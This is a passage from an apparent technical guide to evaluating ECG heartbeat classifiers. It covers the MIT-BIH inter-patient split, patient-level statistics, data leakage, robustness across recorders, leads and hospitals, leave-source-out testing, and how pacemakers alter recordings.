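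| Recording numbers | In DS1, for training | In DS2, for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100–109 | 101, 106, 108, 109 | 100, 103, 105 |
| 111–119 | 112, 114, 115, 116, 118, 119 | 111, 113, 117 |
| 121–124 | 122, 124 | 121, 123 |
| 200–209 | 201, 203, 205, 207, 208, 209 | 200, 202 |
| 210–219 | 215 | 210, 212, 213, 214, 219 |
| 220–228 | 220, 223 | 221, 222, 228 |
| 230–234 | 230 | 231, 232, 233, 234 |

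The two sets are about equally large, but DS2 has nearly twice as many S beats:

| Class | Beats in DS1 | Beats in DS2 |
|---|---|---|
| N | 45,866 | 44,259 |
| S | 944 | 1,837 |
| V | 3,788 | 3,221 |
| F | 415 | 388 |
| Q | 8 | 7 |
| All classes | 51,021 | 49,712 |

De Chazal and colleagues compared twelve versions of their classifier on DS1, picked one and tested it on DS2. That version had a sensitivity of 75.9% and a PPV of 38.5% for class S, and 77.7% and 81.9% for class V. These figures are useful reference points because the method was a fairly simple statistical one based on wave shapes and intervals.

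Anyone who reuses the split should check the lists and the class definitions, because misprinted copies exist and a single missing recording can change the result completely. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) lists the right recordings, but its totals for S and V appear to be swapped. It also puts atrial and nodal escape beats in class S instead of N. This adds about 200 beats to class S in DS2, nearly all from recording 222, so its S results are not directly comparable with those of papers that use the AAMI grouping.

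The split also puts one patient in both the training set (DS1) and the test set (DS2). Recordings 201, in DS1, and 202, in DS2, come from the same 68-year-old man, and PhysioNet notes that both were on the same tape. Only 21 of the 22 test patients are therefore new to the classifier. The effect on the results is small, because recording 202 supplies only 55 of the S beats and 19 of the V beats in DS2. The simplest fix is to drop recording 201 from training, which leaves the test set unchanged.

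A much bigger problem is how few patients supply the rare beats. This table, compiled from PhysioNet's counts, gives the largest contributor to each class:

| Class | Largest contributor in DS1 | Largest contributor in DS2 |
|---|---|---|
| S | Recording 209: 383 of 944 (41%) | Recording 232: 1,382 of 1,837 (75%) |
| V | Recording 208: 992 of 3,788 (26%) | Recording 233: 831 of 3,221 (26%) |
| F | Recording 208: 373 of 415 (90%) | Recording 213: 362 of 388 (93%) |

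A classifier that found every S beat in recording 232 but none in the other 15 recordings that contain them would have a sensitivity of 75%, about the same as de Chazal and colleagues report. A classifier that missed every S beat in recording 232 but found all the others would have a sensitivity of 25%, yet it would be far more useful in a clinic because it would work for 15 of the 16 patients.

The heart in recording 232 is also very unusual. The patient, a 76-year-old woman, has a natural pacemaker so slow that her heart sometimes pauses for up to six seconds. Between pauses, she has runs of atrial beats at an ordinary resting rate of 80 to 90 a minute. The intervals within a run are about equal, so comparing neighbouring intervals does not help to identify the beats after the first. Comparing each interval with her average over the whole recording works better, because the pauses lengthen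 that average to about one second. Small choices in how a developer measures timing can therefore shift the S score for the entire benchmark.

### How much information 49,712 beats contain

Recording 111, in DS2, has 2,123 beats with left bundle branch block and one other beat. A classifier that gets one of those 2,123 wrong will probably get most of the others wrong too, so they are not 2,123 separate tests of the classifier.

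Statisticians describe this with the within-patient correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the errors on two beats from the same patient are no more alike than the errors on beats from different patients. It is 1 if the classifier always gets either all or none of a patient's beats right. With *n* beats in total and *m* beats per patient,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = *n* / design effect.

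DS2 has 49,712 beats from 22 recordings, or about 2,260 per recording. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 2,259 × 0.1, or about 227. The effective sample size is then 49,712 / 227, or about 219, so DS2 carries about as much information as one beat from each of 219 people.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size of DS2 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,108 |
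| 0.1 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 1 | 22 |

An assessor can estimate ρ for a particular classifier from its results for each patient. If ρ is 0.1, a classifier with 95% accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points if the beats are treated as independent. Many published differences between models are smaller than 3 points.

Longer recordings hardly increase the effective sample size, because each patient counts as at most 1/ρ independent beats, or 10 when ρ is 0.1. Recording the same 22 people for a whole day would raise the effective sample size from 219 to 220, whereas adding 22 more people would double it. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 384 independent beats, which at the same ρ means at least 39 patients, each with many beats of the arrhythmia.

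The formula assumes that every patient contributes the same number of beats, which is far from true for class S. A standard correction replaces *m* with a value found by squaring each patient's beat count, adding the squares, and dividing by the total number of beats. For the S beats in DS2, this gives an *m* of 1,068 and an effective sample size of 17. A sensitivity of 76% would then have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

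The best remedy is to resample by patient. The assessor draws 22 patients at random from the 22 in DS2, allowing repeats, keeps all the beats of each patient drawn, and recalculates the sensitivity. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval that accounts for the clustering. About 36% of the draws leave out recording 232, so the interval for class S is bound to be wide.

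The results table in *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (2026) shows how wide the intervals can be when each recording is treated as one cluster. The unadapted model detects 18.3% of the S beats in DS2, with an interval from 6.1% to 71.0%. The interval for V beats, which come from more patients, is narrower, from 91.9% to 98.8%. Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.593, with an interval from 0.583 to 0.603. Resampling 22 patients seems unlikely to produce such a narrow interval, because one patient supplies three quarters of the S beats and another supplies nearly all the F beats.

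Results for each patient are just as important, and they need no statistics. A table with one row per patient would show whether a classifier with 75% sensitivity detected three quarters of the beats in every patient, or all of the beats in one patient and none in the others. The table should give the number of beats as well as the percentage, because some patients have very few. Of the 16 recordings in DS2 with S beats, ten have fewer than 30 and three have only one, so sensitivity in those three can only be 0% or 100%.

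Cross-validation by patient makes better use of a small database. In *A framework for comparative study of databases and computational methods*, Merdjanovska and Rashkovska (2023) divide the patients into ten groups with a similar mix of classes. Each group serves once as the test set, so every patient is tested with a model trained only on other patients. For databases with very few patients, they suggest holding out one patient at a time. On MIT-BIH, cross-validation by patient nearly doubles the number of test patients, but half of the database's S beats will still fall in whichever group includes recording 232.

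### Checking for hidden leakage

A paper can describe its split as inter-patient even though the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. Cao and colleagues concluded from one study's evaluation procedure that its split was intra-patient, although the study reported testing on new patients. The quickest check is to add up the rows of the confusion matrix, the table that compares true and predicted labels. For DS2 with the AAMI classes, the rows should total 44,259 N, 1,837 S, 3,221 V, 388 F and 7 Q beats, to within a beat or two. A total of 556 S beats, a fifth of those in the database, suggests a random 80/20 split. Well over a thousand Q beats mean that the test set includes the paced recordings.

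Some databases contain several recordings from the same person, so a random split by recording can put one patient in both the training and test sets. Merdjanovska and Rashkovska treat databases with recording-level labels as having one recording per patient, but PTB-XL has about 21,800 recordings from fewer than 19,000 people. Developers should use its ready-made groups, which keep each person's recordings together. INCART's 75 recordings come from only 32 Holter recordings, so splitting it by file number also puts the same patients in both sets. If a database has no patient numbers, matching ages, sexes and medications can reveal recordings from the same person. Recordings 201 and 202 in the MIT-BIH database match on all three.

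Oversampling before the data are split can leak test data into the training set. Developers often copy rare beats until every class is equally large, so that the network doesn't learn to label every beat N. In MIT-BIH, each F beat would need about 112 copies. If the developer then splits the beats at random, almost every F beat in the test set has an identical copy in the training set. Other methods create artificial beats by blending two real ones, and these can carry a test patient's features into the training set even when the split is by patient. Cao and colleagues avoided both problems by balancing only DS1, the training set.

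The test set should keep the natural proportions of beat types. According to Cao and colleagues, the developers of the 2018 network had balanced their test set too, and reported a PPV of 98.9% for class S. On the natural mix of beats, the rebuilt network's PPV was 38.1%, even though the split was still intra-patient. Its sensitivity was only slightly lower (82.6% against 89.0%). Leaving out difficult patients also inflates the results. Cao and colleagues mention a study that used only 14 of the 47 people in the database.

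Scaling usually leaks less information from the test patients. Many classifiers subtract an average from the signal and divide by its spread, and both numbers should come from the training patients alone. Scaling each recording by its own average is legitimate if the device can do the same in use. A Holter laboratory has the whole recording before analysis starts, but a bedside monitor does not, so results from a test that scales each beat using later ones would not apply to the monitor.

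Tuning on the test set is common and hard for outsiders to detect. A developer who trains for 100 rounds and reports the round with the best DS2 score has used the test labels to choose the model. The same problem arises when developers use DS2 scores to choose a threshold, a filter or a set of features. Li and colleagues instead set aside a tenth of their training data for choosing a threshold, and Merdjanovska and Rashkovska use a separate group of patients to decide when to stop training. An assessor should ask which data guided each choice and how many times the developers looked at the test results. Even careful developers can't fully avoid the problem with DS2, because researchers have compared methods on the same 22 recordings since 2004 and tend to build on whatever scored well there.

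An inter-patient accuracy above 99% on MIT-BIH is suspicious because it allows fewer than 500 errors in DS2, where Li and colleagues' best system makes about 2,400. Silva and colleagues' review classifies two papers with an overall accuracy above 99% as inter-patient. For one of them, by Sannino and De Pietro, the review's table gives 99.09%, but its text gives 99.68% "across the entire dataset", which would include the training patients. Sensitivity for class S in the review's inter-patient entries ranges from 39.1% to 98.3%, a spread so large that differences in testing probably explain part of it.

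Such a score can have an innocent explanation. Some classifiers first adapt to each patient using a few minutes of that person's labelled beats. This is acceptable if the intended use allows for it, but the result isn't comparable with a test on patients the classifier has never seen. The score may also be the accuracy for a single class, which is 96.3% for class S in DS2 even if a program never reports an S beat. If neither explanation applies, the assessor should ask for the code and the recording lists, and retrain the model with each patient's recordings entirely in either the training set or the test set.

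## Testing across devices, leads and hospitals

A classifier that works on unseen patients from one database can still fail when the recorder or the hospital changes. Either change can cause a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the classifier receives in use. The difference may be in the signal, the patients or the labels, and an assessor can't tell which from a low score at a new hospital. The assessor can separate some of these causes by testing the classifier on the same recordings with one property altered at a time.

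### What a new recorder changes

Sampling rates vary widely. Of the four databases that *FOUND-AF* (2026) compares, one has 128 samples per second and another has 300. Resampling to a common rate makes a given number of samples cover the same length of time in every recording. But a program that lowers the rate by just dropping samples turns high frequencies into false low ones, an error called aliasing. To prevent this, it should first filter out frequencies above half the new rate. An assessor can test the whole program by running it on copies of the same recordings at several rates and counting how many labels change.

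De Waele, Fontaine and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized ECG Heartbeat Classification Using Time-Series Transformers*, ran a harder version of this test. They resampled INCART to nine rates between 100 and 500 Hz for training, then tested on eight rates in between, such as 125 and 175 Hz, in 15 patients left out of training. They used two designs, a convolutional network and a transformer. The transformer compares every part of the input with every other part and needs separate information about each sample's position. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for N, S and V. The 257 Hz column is for networks trained and tested only at that rate.

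| Network | RR intervals in milliseconds added? | 257 Hz | Unseen rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | No | 67.0% | 69.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| Transformer, given sample positions | No | 88.2% | 64.8% |
| Transformer, given sample times | No | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Transformer, given sample times | Yes | 89.9% | 92.7% |

Only the networks with some measure of real time exceeded 90% at unseen sampling rates. The results are probably optimistic, because the team used the evaluation patients to decide when to stop training the convolutional network. They also discarded any beat whose two neighbouring intervals totalled more than two seconds, which removes most beats at heart rates below 60. Every copy came from the same 257 Hz recordings, so the test did not vary the filters or electrodes.

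Filters differ at least as much as sampling rates. Of the 58 home devices in *Electrocardiogram Devices for Home Use*, only 26 had a stated frequency range. The lower limit varied from 0.03 to 1 Hz and the upper from 25 to 1,000 Hz. A lower limit set too high distorts slow waves such as the T wave, while an upper limit set too low rounds off the QRS complex and can erase pacing artefacts.

An assessor can imitate a new recorder's filter on existing recordings. *A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) did this with lead I recordings from 30 patients, keeping only frequencies between about 0.5 and 40 Hz and rounding the voltages to 4,096 levels. Because each patient served as their own comparison, any difference had to come from the simulated circuits. The processing preserved the measurements that the algorithm needed, but the algorithm detects thickened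 heart muscle, not arrhythmias. Thirty patients are also too few to rule out a modest problem, because even if no label changes in 30 recordings, the true rate of changed labels could be as high as 10%. Filtering also cannot imitate a recorder with a wider frequency range than the original, because it cannot restore frequencies that were never stored.

When a classifier is tested on another database, the patients and recorders change along with the filtering, so the test can't show how many of the errors the change in filtering caused. *Cross-dataset ECG classification using deep metric learning* (2026) had this problem. It trained on filtered recordings from three databases and tested on unfiltered recordings from a fourth, where the baseline method was 85.7% accurate.

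ECG databases also store amplitude on different scales. MIT-BIH files use 200 units per millivolt and PTB-XL files use 1,000, so the same QRS complex is five times taller in PTB-XL if a program doesn't convert the values to millivolts. Many developers instead scale each recording to a fixed range, but then one large artefact can flatten every heartbeat. The classifier also loses the absolute voltage, which doctors use to recognise abnormally small QRS complexes. Developers can quickly check for these problems by halving and doubling the voltages, then adding a single artificial spike, and seeing whether the labels change.

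Leads with the same name can be recorded from different places on the body. A standard hospital ECG records lead II from electrodes on the limbs, while most MIT-BIH recordings use electrodes on the chest for it. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* describes a good way to measure the effect of placement. The researchers recorded the same people under 12 conditions in quick succession, including chest electrodes one rib space too high or too low and an arm electrode moved to the torso. They were testing a program that estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm, so they excluded people whose frequent arrhythmias delayed the recording. A test of an arrhythmia classifier would need to include these people.

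Removing leads can lower scores much more. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer* (2026) compares several large pretrained networks on a Brazilian database. One of them, ST-MEM, scored 98.6 with all twelve leads, 71.6 with lead II alone and 8.7 with lead I alone. Another, ECGFounder, scored 95.5, 73.3 and 79.4 in the same three tests. A good result with twelve leads or with lead II is therefore not enough to show that a network will work on a watch. The test should use the exact lead that the intended recorder supplies.

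Electrodes can also come loose during a recording. In *HeartBeatAI*, Gupta, Panwar and Roy (2026) blanked out one to three random leads per recording. With three leads missing, average F1 fell by 14% for their network and by more than 35% for a simpler one. They also added random noise with up to about a third of the ECG's power, but random noise is a poor imitation of a moving electrode, which can produce shapes that look like ventricular beats. PhysioNet offers recordings of real electrode-motion noise, which an assessor can add to clean ECGs at increasing strengths.

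None of these simulations fully reproduces a new device. The most direct test is to have the same people wear the old and new recorders at the same time and compare the classifier's labels beat by beat. Both recorders then capture the same heartbeats, so any disagreement comes from the recorders.

### What a new hospital changes

A classifier with the same error rates in two hospitals can have a much lower positive predictive value (PPV) in the one where the arrhythmia is rarer. *A pyramid-like model for heartbeat classification from ECG recordings* tested a classifier on INCART. The classifier detected 79.4% of the S beats, but its PPV was only 15.4% because it mislabeled 4.5% of N beats and 8.1% of V beats as S. Only about 1% of INCART's beats are S, compared with 3.7% in DS2, the usual MIT-BIH test set. At the same error rates, the classifier would produce 1,458 correct S labels and 2,275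 false ones on DS2, a PPV of 39%. More than half of the gap in PPV between the two databases would therefore come from the mix of beats.

A classifier's error rates can change with the patients tested, because older and sicker patients have more unusual heartbeats. Assessors should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity within groups of similar age and diagnosis before attributing a difference to the recorder.

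Labels can differ even when the hearts don't. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined 103,438 twelve-lead ECGs from five sources. The percentages in this table come from their counts:

| Source | ECGs | Atrial fibrillation | Atrial flutter | Sinus bradycardia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo, China | 43,814 | 4.1% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
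| CPSC, China | 6,110 | 22.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Georgia, US | 8,892 | 6.4% | 2.1% | 18.9% |
| PTB and PTB-XL, mainly Germany | 21,348 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Shandong, China | 23,274 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 11.6% |

Atrial flutter, in which the atria beat very fast but regularly, is more than four times as common as atrial fibrillation in the first source. In the other four, fibrillation is three to 25 times as common as flutter. Differences between patients alone are unlikely to explain this reversal. If the labellers in Shaoxing and Ningbo called some rhythms flutter that other hospitals would call fibrillation, no classifier could match both sets of labels.

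The Shandong hospital also used a different coding system, which had no separate label for sinus rhythm in abnormal ECGs. Leinonen and colleagues added the missing labels using a statistical model that predicted sinus rhythm from the other diagnoses, so roughly 3,000 of the sinus rhythm labels treated as correct are themselves predictions.

Researchers who start from the same database can get different labels. Leinonen and colleagues count 231 Georgia ECGs with left bundle branch block, while Gupta and colleagues count 610, even though they selected fewer Georgia ECGs overall. In PTB-XL, Leinonen and colleagues count no ECGs with right bundle branch block, while Gupta and colleagues count 407. At least part of the difference must come from how they grouped the codes.

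Missing sinus bradycardia labels are easy to find. The label means a sinus rhythm slower than 60 beats a minute, so an assessor can calculate the heart rate from the RR intervals and count the slow sinus-rhythm recordings that lack it. For flutter and other labels that need judgement, the same cardiologists should relabel a random sample from every source without seeing the old labels or the source. If the classifier scores higher against the new labels, part of the original drop came from differences in how the sources labelled their recordings.

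### How easily a network recognises the source

Leinonen and colleagues also trained a network to identify which of the five sources an ECG came from. Always naming the largest source would be right 42.4% of the time. The network was right 62.5% of the time when given only the diagnoses, and 96.9% when given the ECG and the patient's age and sex. Adding the diagnoses to the ECG, age and sex raised this only to 97.3%. One possible clue is the length of the recording, since the researchers padded short ECGs with zeros and some sources contain longer recordings than others.

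A network can distinguish recorders within one site. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) used 8,888 PTB-XL recordings from two models of recorder and kept each patient's recordings together when splitting the data. Features that ECGFounder extracted from the signal distinguished the two recorders with an AUC of 0.959. Using the patient's age, sex and diagnosis instead gave an AUC of 0.750, which rose to 0.839 when the year of recording was added. The recorders were evidently in use at different times, so the network may have detected changes in working practice as well as in hardware.

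The odds of the diagnosis under study were 11 to 12 times as high on one recorder as on the other, so a classifier could do well by recognising the recorder, then fail at a hospital that uses the same recorder model for a different mix of patients. Being able to identify the recorder from an ECG doesn't prove that a diagnostic classifier relies on it, but an assessor can easily repeat the test after each correction for sampling rate, filter or amplitude. If the recorder can still be identified with about 97% accuracy, large differences between the two recorders' signals remain.

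### Leave-source-out testing

In ordinary cross-validation, a developer pools the recordings from all sources and splits them at random, often into four or five parts. Every hospital then has recordings in both the training and test sets, even if no patient does. In leave-source-out testing, the developer instead holds back one whole source at a time for testing and trains on the rest.

Leinonen and colleagues measured how well each method predicts performance at a new hospital. They set aside one of the five sources, used both methods to estimate performance from the other four, then trained a final model on all four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each source set aside in turn. The error is the estimated AUC minus the AUC on the source set aside, so a positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

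They tested four kinds of model: a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between layers), a transformer, logistic regression and XGBoost. The last two are simpler methods and used 20 measurements of lead II plus age and sex. Each model predicted 17 labels. The table shows macro-AUC, the average of the AUCs for the labels, with the standard deviation of the five errors in brackets.

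| Model | Average error, four-fold cross-validation | Average error, leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.0005 (0.045) |
| XGBoost | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the performance of all four models. Leave-source-out testing was much closer on average, but individual estimates could still be far off. For the residual network, the typical error, which combines the average error and the scatter, fell only from 0.159 to 0.137. For the transformer, it barely changed, from 0.048 to 0.045, because the estimates went from too high to too low.

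Five sources are also too few to establish that the average error is near zero. With a standard deviation of 0.137, the 95% confidence interval for the residual network's average error runs from about −0.18 to +0.16. That interval assumes the five errors are independent, although the training sets overlap. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 30 sources. The evidence that ordinary cross-validation is too optimistic is stronger, because its error was in the same direction for all four models. When the team trained on one source at a time and tested on the others, 39 of 40 average errors were also positive.

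Some models scored higher on the Shandong recordings than in cross-validation on their training data. These recordings may be easier to classify, because nearly 60% of them are normal and the patients are about ten years younger than those in the other sources. A good result at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work at another.

To run the test properly, a developer should:

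1. Merge databases that share a hospital or patients. Leinonen and colleagues treated PTB and PTB-XL as one source for this reason.
2. Agree on the label definitions before training, and drop labels that too few sources use. Leinonen and colleagues kept only those with at least 50 examples in each of at least four sources.
3. Hold back one source and make every choice without it, including scaling, thresholds and when to stop training. If there are several designs to choose from, a second round of leave-source-out testing within the training sources can decide between them.
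4. Repeat for each source, and report sensitivity, specificity and PPV for each class and source at the threshold fixed in training.

The average doesn't show how bad the worst case is, which is what a hospital most needs to know. With five sources, the worst result is only the worst of five, so it may understate the risk at a new hospital. With two or three, holding one out also removes much of the variety in the training data, so the result may be too pessimistic. The test can't cover conditions that are missing from every source. Three of Leinonen and colleagues' five sources are Chinese and supply 71% of the recordings. All five contain only twelve-lead ECGs, so the results don't directly measure performance on a patch or a watch. The final model, trained on every source, still needs external validation.

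### Moving between beat databases

The most detailed recent comparison for beat-level classifiers comes from Li and colleagues, who trained DeepArrhythmia, the language-model system described earlier, on each of four databases and tested it on all four. The databases were MIT-BIH, INCART, the MIT-BIH Supraventricular database (78 recordings) and VitalDB (482 recordings made during surgery). The scores are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each beat gets exactly one label.

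| Trained on | Tested on MIT-BIH | Tested on Supraventricular | Tested on INCART | Tested on VitalDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | 95.2% | 92.7% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| Supraventricular | 93.5% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 64.8% |
| INCART | 92.4% | 89.4% | 97.9% | 67.4% |
| VitalDB | 58.4% | 9.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% |
| *Every beat labelled N* | 88.3% | 88.9% | 86.2% | 67.4% |

The matched scores average 95% and the unmatched ones 70%. The last row shows an older method from the same study, a support vector machine. When the database changed, it often labelled everything N, so it got the same score from different training sets. Only five of DeepArrhythmia's twelve unmatched scores beat the support vector machine's. None of those five were on VitalDB, where the version trained on INCART got exactly the same score as a program that never reports an arrhythmia.

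Which database is used for training matters as much as which two are paired. Training on INCART and testing on MIT-BIH gave 92.4%, but the reverse gave 55.4%. VitalDB was the worst training set, probably because 29% of its beats are S, compared with 1% to 7% in the others. Li and colleagues found that the classifier trained on VitalDB assigned far too many beats to a single abnormal class.

The experiment can't show what caused the rest, because it changed the patients, leads, sampling rates and class mix together. Sampling rate could contribute, since DeepArrhythmia receives each recording at its original rate and measures intervals in samples. An interval of 0.8 seconds is 288 samples in MIT-BIH but only 206 in INCART, so a normal beat could look early. But the Supraventricular database, at 128 Hz, differs even more from MIT-BIH, and the version trained on MIT-BIH scored 92.7% on it. The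 support vector machine reached 93.8% when trained on MIT-BIH and tested on INCART, so a classifier can score well across these two databases. Each DeepArrhythmia score comes from only a tenth of the test data.

Accuracy again hides the weakness on rare classes. *ECG heartbeat classification using progressive moving average transform* reports three transfers with an overall accuracy between 95% and 96%:

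| Trained on | Tested on | Sensitivity, class S | F1, class S | F1, class V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | INCART | 45.5% | 44.0% | 84.2% |
| MIT-BIH | European ST-T | 45.6% | 29.2% | 50.1% |
| INCART | MIT-BIH | 15.4% | 22.8% | 80.1% |

Some papers use "cross-dataset" for experiments that train and test on the same database. De Waele and colleagues' cross-dataset test retrains the networks on DS1 and tests them on DS2, both parts of MIT-BIH. The convolutional network did much better than the transformer (92.7% against 77.1% balanced accuracy, both with RR intervals). This test shows whether a design works on a second database, but not whether a network trained on INCART would work on MIT-BIH. *An enhanced hypergraph CNN with adaptive focal loss* likewise presents INCART results as cross-database generalization but describes training on INCART. Its test set contains 3,674 supraventricular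 beats, although Li and colleagues count only 1,960 in the whole database. An assessor should ask where the extra beats came from, since copied or artificial beats would make the test unrealistic.

### Why atrial fibrillation carries over better

Atrial fibrillation shows up mainly in the timing of many heartbeats. Filters, amplitude and lead position hardly affect the time between R peaks, as long as the program can find the peaks. An ectopic beat may be a single beat in the recording, and recognising it can depend on a small P wave or the exact shape of the QRS complex, both of which vary much more between recorders.

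Gupta and colleagues' leave-source-out results mostly fit this explanation. The researchers trained on three of four hospital databases at a time and tested on the fourth, using seven labels: normal, atrial fibrillation, early atrial beats, early ventricular beats, two kinds of bundle branch block and first-degree heart block.

| Held-out source | Average F1, trained on the same source | Average F1, source held out | F1 for atrial fibrillation, source held out |
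|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| CPSC 2018 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Georgia | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| PTB-XL | 0.75 | 0.42 | Not given |

By contrast, F1 was 0.31 for early atrial beats in CPSC 2018 and about 0.03 for early ventricular beats in Georgia. The Georgia figure warrants caution because only 17 of the 6,676 Georgia recordings carry that label. Even a classifier that found all 17 with 99% specificity would raise 67 false alarms and have an F1 of only 0.34.

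The average F1 on the Chapman data makes the network look better than it is. The team selected only normal recordings and atrial fibrillation from that source. The network's accuracy was 69%, while labelling everything normal would score 77%. Its F1 for atrial fibrillation was 0.93, so few of the errors can involve that label. Most must be normal recordings that the network assigned to conditions absent from the selection. These would be false alarms in a hospital, but the average F1 largely leaves them out because it covers only the two labels present.

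Larger recordings tell a similar story. Wang, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification*, trained a network on patch recordings from 11,000 people and tested it on three other databases. For single 30-second windows, the results for atrial fibrillation were:

| Test database | People | AUC | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
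| MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation | 25 | 0.990 | 95.7% |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 47 | 0.926 | 79.6% |
| Long-Term AF | 84 | 0.943 | 71.8% |

The AUC for atrial flutter was less consistent, at 0.690 on the first database and 0.904 on the second. Flutter can produce regular RR intervals, so timing alone is often not enough to detect it.

A high AUC on new data also doesn't mean that the original threshold still works. If a new recorder lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but fewer patients score above the threshold. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), two networks trained on PTB-XL detected atrial fibrillation in three new databases with AUCs above 0.93. But one network labelled only 22.9% of windows as atrial fibrillation, apparently in the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation database, where Wang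 and colleagues find it in 38.7% of windows. If the windows are comparable, the network missed at least four in ten of the windows with atrial fibrillation.

*AF-Mamba* (2026), on predicting the onset of atrial fibrillation, shows the same problem more clearly. Across six pairs of held-out databases, the model's AUC ranged from 0.797 to 0.991, but its sensitivity ranged from 25% to 94% and its specificity from 61% to 100%. Each pair took its atrial fibrillation patients from one database and its comparison group from another, so differences between recorders could have raised or lowered the scores. Given these ranges, an assessor should ask for sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the developer fixed beforehand. Wang and colleagues' specificities assume a threshold that gives 90% sensitivity in each database, which a new hospital can find only with its own labelled recordings.

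## How a pacemaker changes the recording

A pacemaker's pulses can leave pacing artefacts on an ECG, spikes so brief that many recorders fail to capture them, and the heartbeat after a pulse often has a different shape from the patient's natural beats. A classifier can mistake the artefacts for heartbeats or misclassify the paced beats. Filtering out every artefact prevents the first error, but it also removes the best evidence that the wide beats after the artefacts are paced.

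### What a pacemaker does

Most people with a pacemaker have a heart that beats too slowly, either because its natural pacemaker fires too rarely or because impulses fail to get from the atria to the ventricles. The device sits under the skin of the chest, and one to three wires run through the veins to the heart. Modern pacemakers also detect natural beats through these wires and usually deliver a pulse only when a beat is late.

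Doctors describe pacing modes with a code, which Tsibulko, Iliev and Jekova (2014) explain in *A Review on Pacemakers*. The first letter is the chamber the device paces, the second is the chamber where it detects natural beats, and the third is its response to them. A VVI pacemaker paces the ventricle, detects beats there, and inhibits its pulse when it detects one. If its rate is 60 a minute, every ventricular beat restarts a one-second timer, and the pacemaker sends a pulse only if the timer runs out. An AAI pacemaker does the same in the atrium. A DDD, or dual-chamber, pacemaker detects beats and paces in both chambers. It paces the atrium if no atrial beat arrives in time, then waits a set interval, the AV delay, and paces the ventricles if the impulse hasn't reached them. One patient's recording can therefore switch from beat to beat between a paced atrium, a paced ventricle, both and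 neither.

Two other types of pacing differ in where the wires go. Biventricular pacing adds a wire to the left ventricle, for people with heart failure whose ventricles contract out of step. Conduction-system pacing stimulates the heart's own fast pathways, either at the His bundle, which carries impulses into the ventricles, or near the left bundle branch.

### The heartbeat after the pulse

Atrial pacing produces a P wave, which sometimes has an unusual shape. The impulse then takes the patient's usual route through the ventricles, so the QRS complex keeps its usual shape. Pacing at the tip of the right ventricle changes the QRS complex substantially, because the impulse spreads through the muscle, as in a ventricular ectopic beat. Das, Das and Mandal (2021), in *Left bundle branch area pacing*, describe the result as a wide QRS complex with the pattern of left bundle branch block.

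Pacing near the left bundle branch usually gives a narrower QRS complex. The table shows average QRS widths from Das and colleagues, from an earlier study they cite, and from *Long-term outcomes of left bundle branch area pacing versus biventricular pacing*, a follow-up study of 41 people with heart failure. The patients differed, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | Right ventricle | Both ventricles | Left bundle branch area |
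|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 135 ms | – | 116 ms |
| Earlier study they cite | 155 ms | – | 112 ms |
| Heart failure study | – | 157 ms | 129 ms |

Left bundle branch area pacing produces narrow QRS complexes on average, but in the heart failure study, 8 of the 21 people paced this way still had complexes wider than 130 ms.

Pacing changes the shape of the recorded beat as well as its width. In lead V1, on the right side of the breastbone, 46 of Das and colleagues' 60 patients with left bundle branch area pacing had a downward wave followed by an upward one, which resembles right bundle branch block. A classifier whose only paced training examples came from right ventricular pacing has learned the opposite pattern. *Updated Meta‐Analysis of Left Bundle Branch Area Pacing Versus Right Ventricular Pacing* (Ishaque, Abela and colleagues, 2026) describes right ventricular pacing as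 the long-standing standard treatment and left bundle branch area pacing as a newer alternative, so nearly all paced beats in older collections are likely to come from right ventricular pacing.

If a natural impulse reaches the ventricles just as the pacemaker fires, the result is a fusion beat, with a shape between that of a natural beat and a paced one. Doctors may produce fusion deliberately. One of Das and colleagues' patients had left bundle branch block and a natural QRS complex of 145 ms. Pacing with a short AV delay narrowed it to 110 ms, and adjusting the delay so that the natural impulse activated the right ventricle narrowed it to 100 ms. If the pulse comes too late to affect the beat, the recording shows an artefact on top of a natural QRS complex, which doctors call pseudo-fusion, so an artefact near a QRS complex doesn't prove that the beat is paced.

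The strength of the pacing pulse also affects the recording. *The Physiologic Mechanisms of Paced QRS Narrowing During Left Bundle Branch Pacing* explains that a weak pulse may activate only the left bundle branch and produce a QRS complex wider than 120 ms, while a stronger one also activates the surrounding muscle and changes the shape. A routine adjustment to pulse strength at the pacemaker clinic can therefore change the beats a classifier receives from the same patient on the same recorder.

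### Why the artefact is often missing

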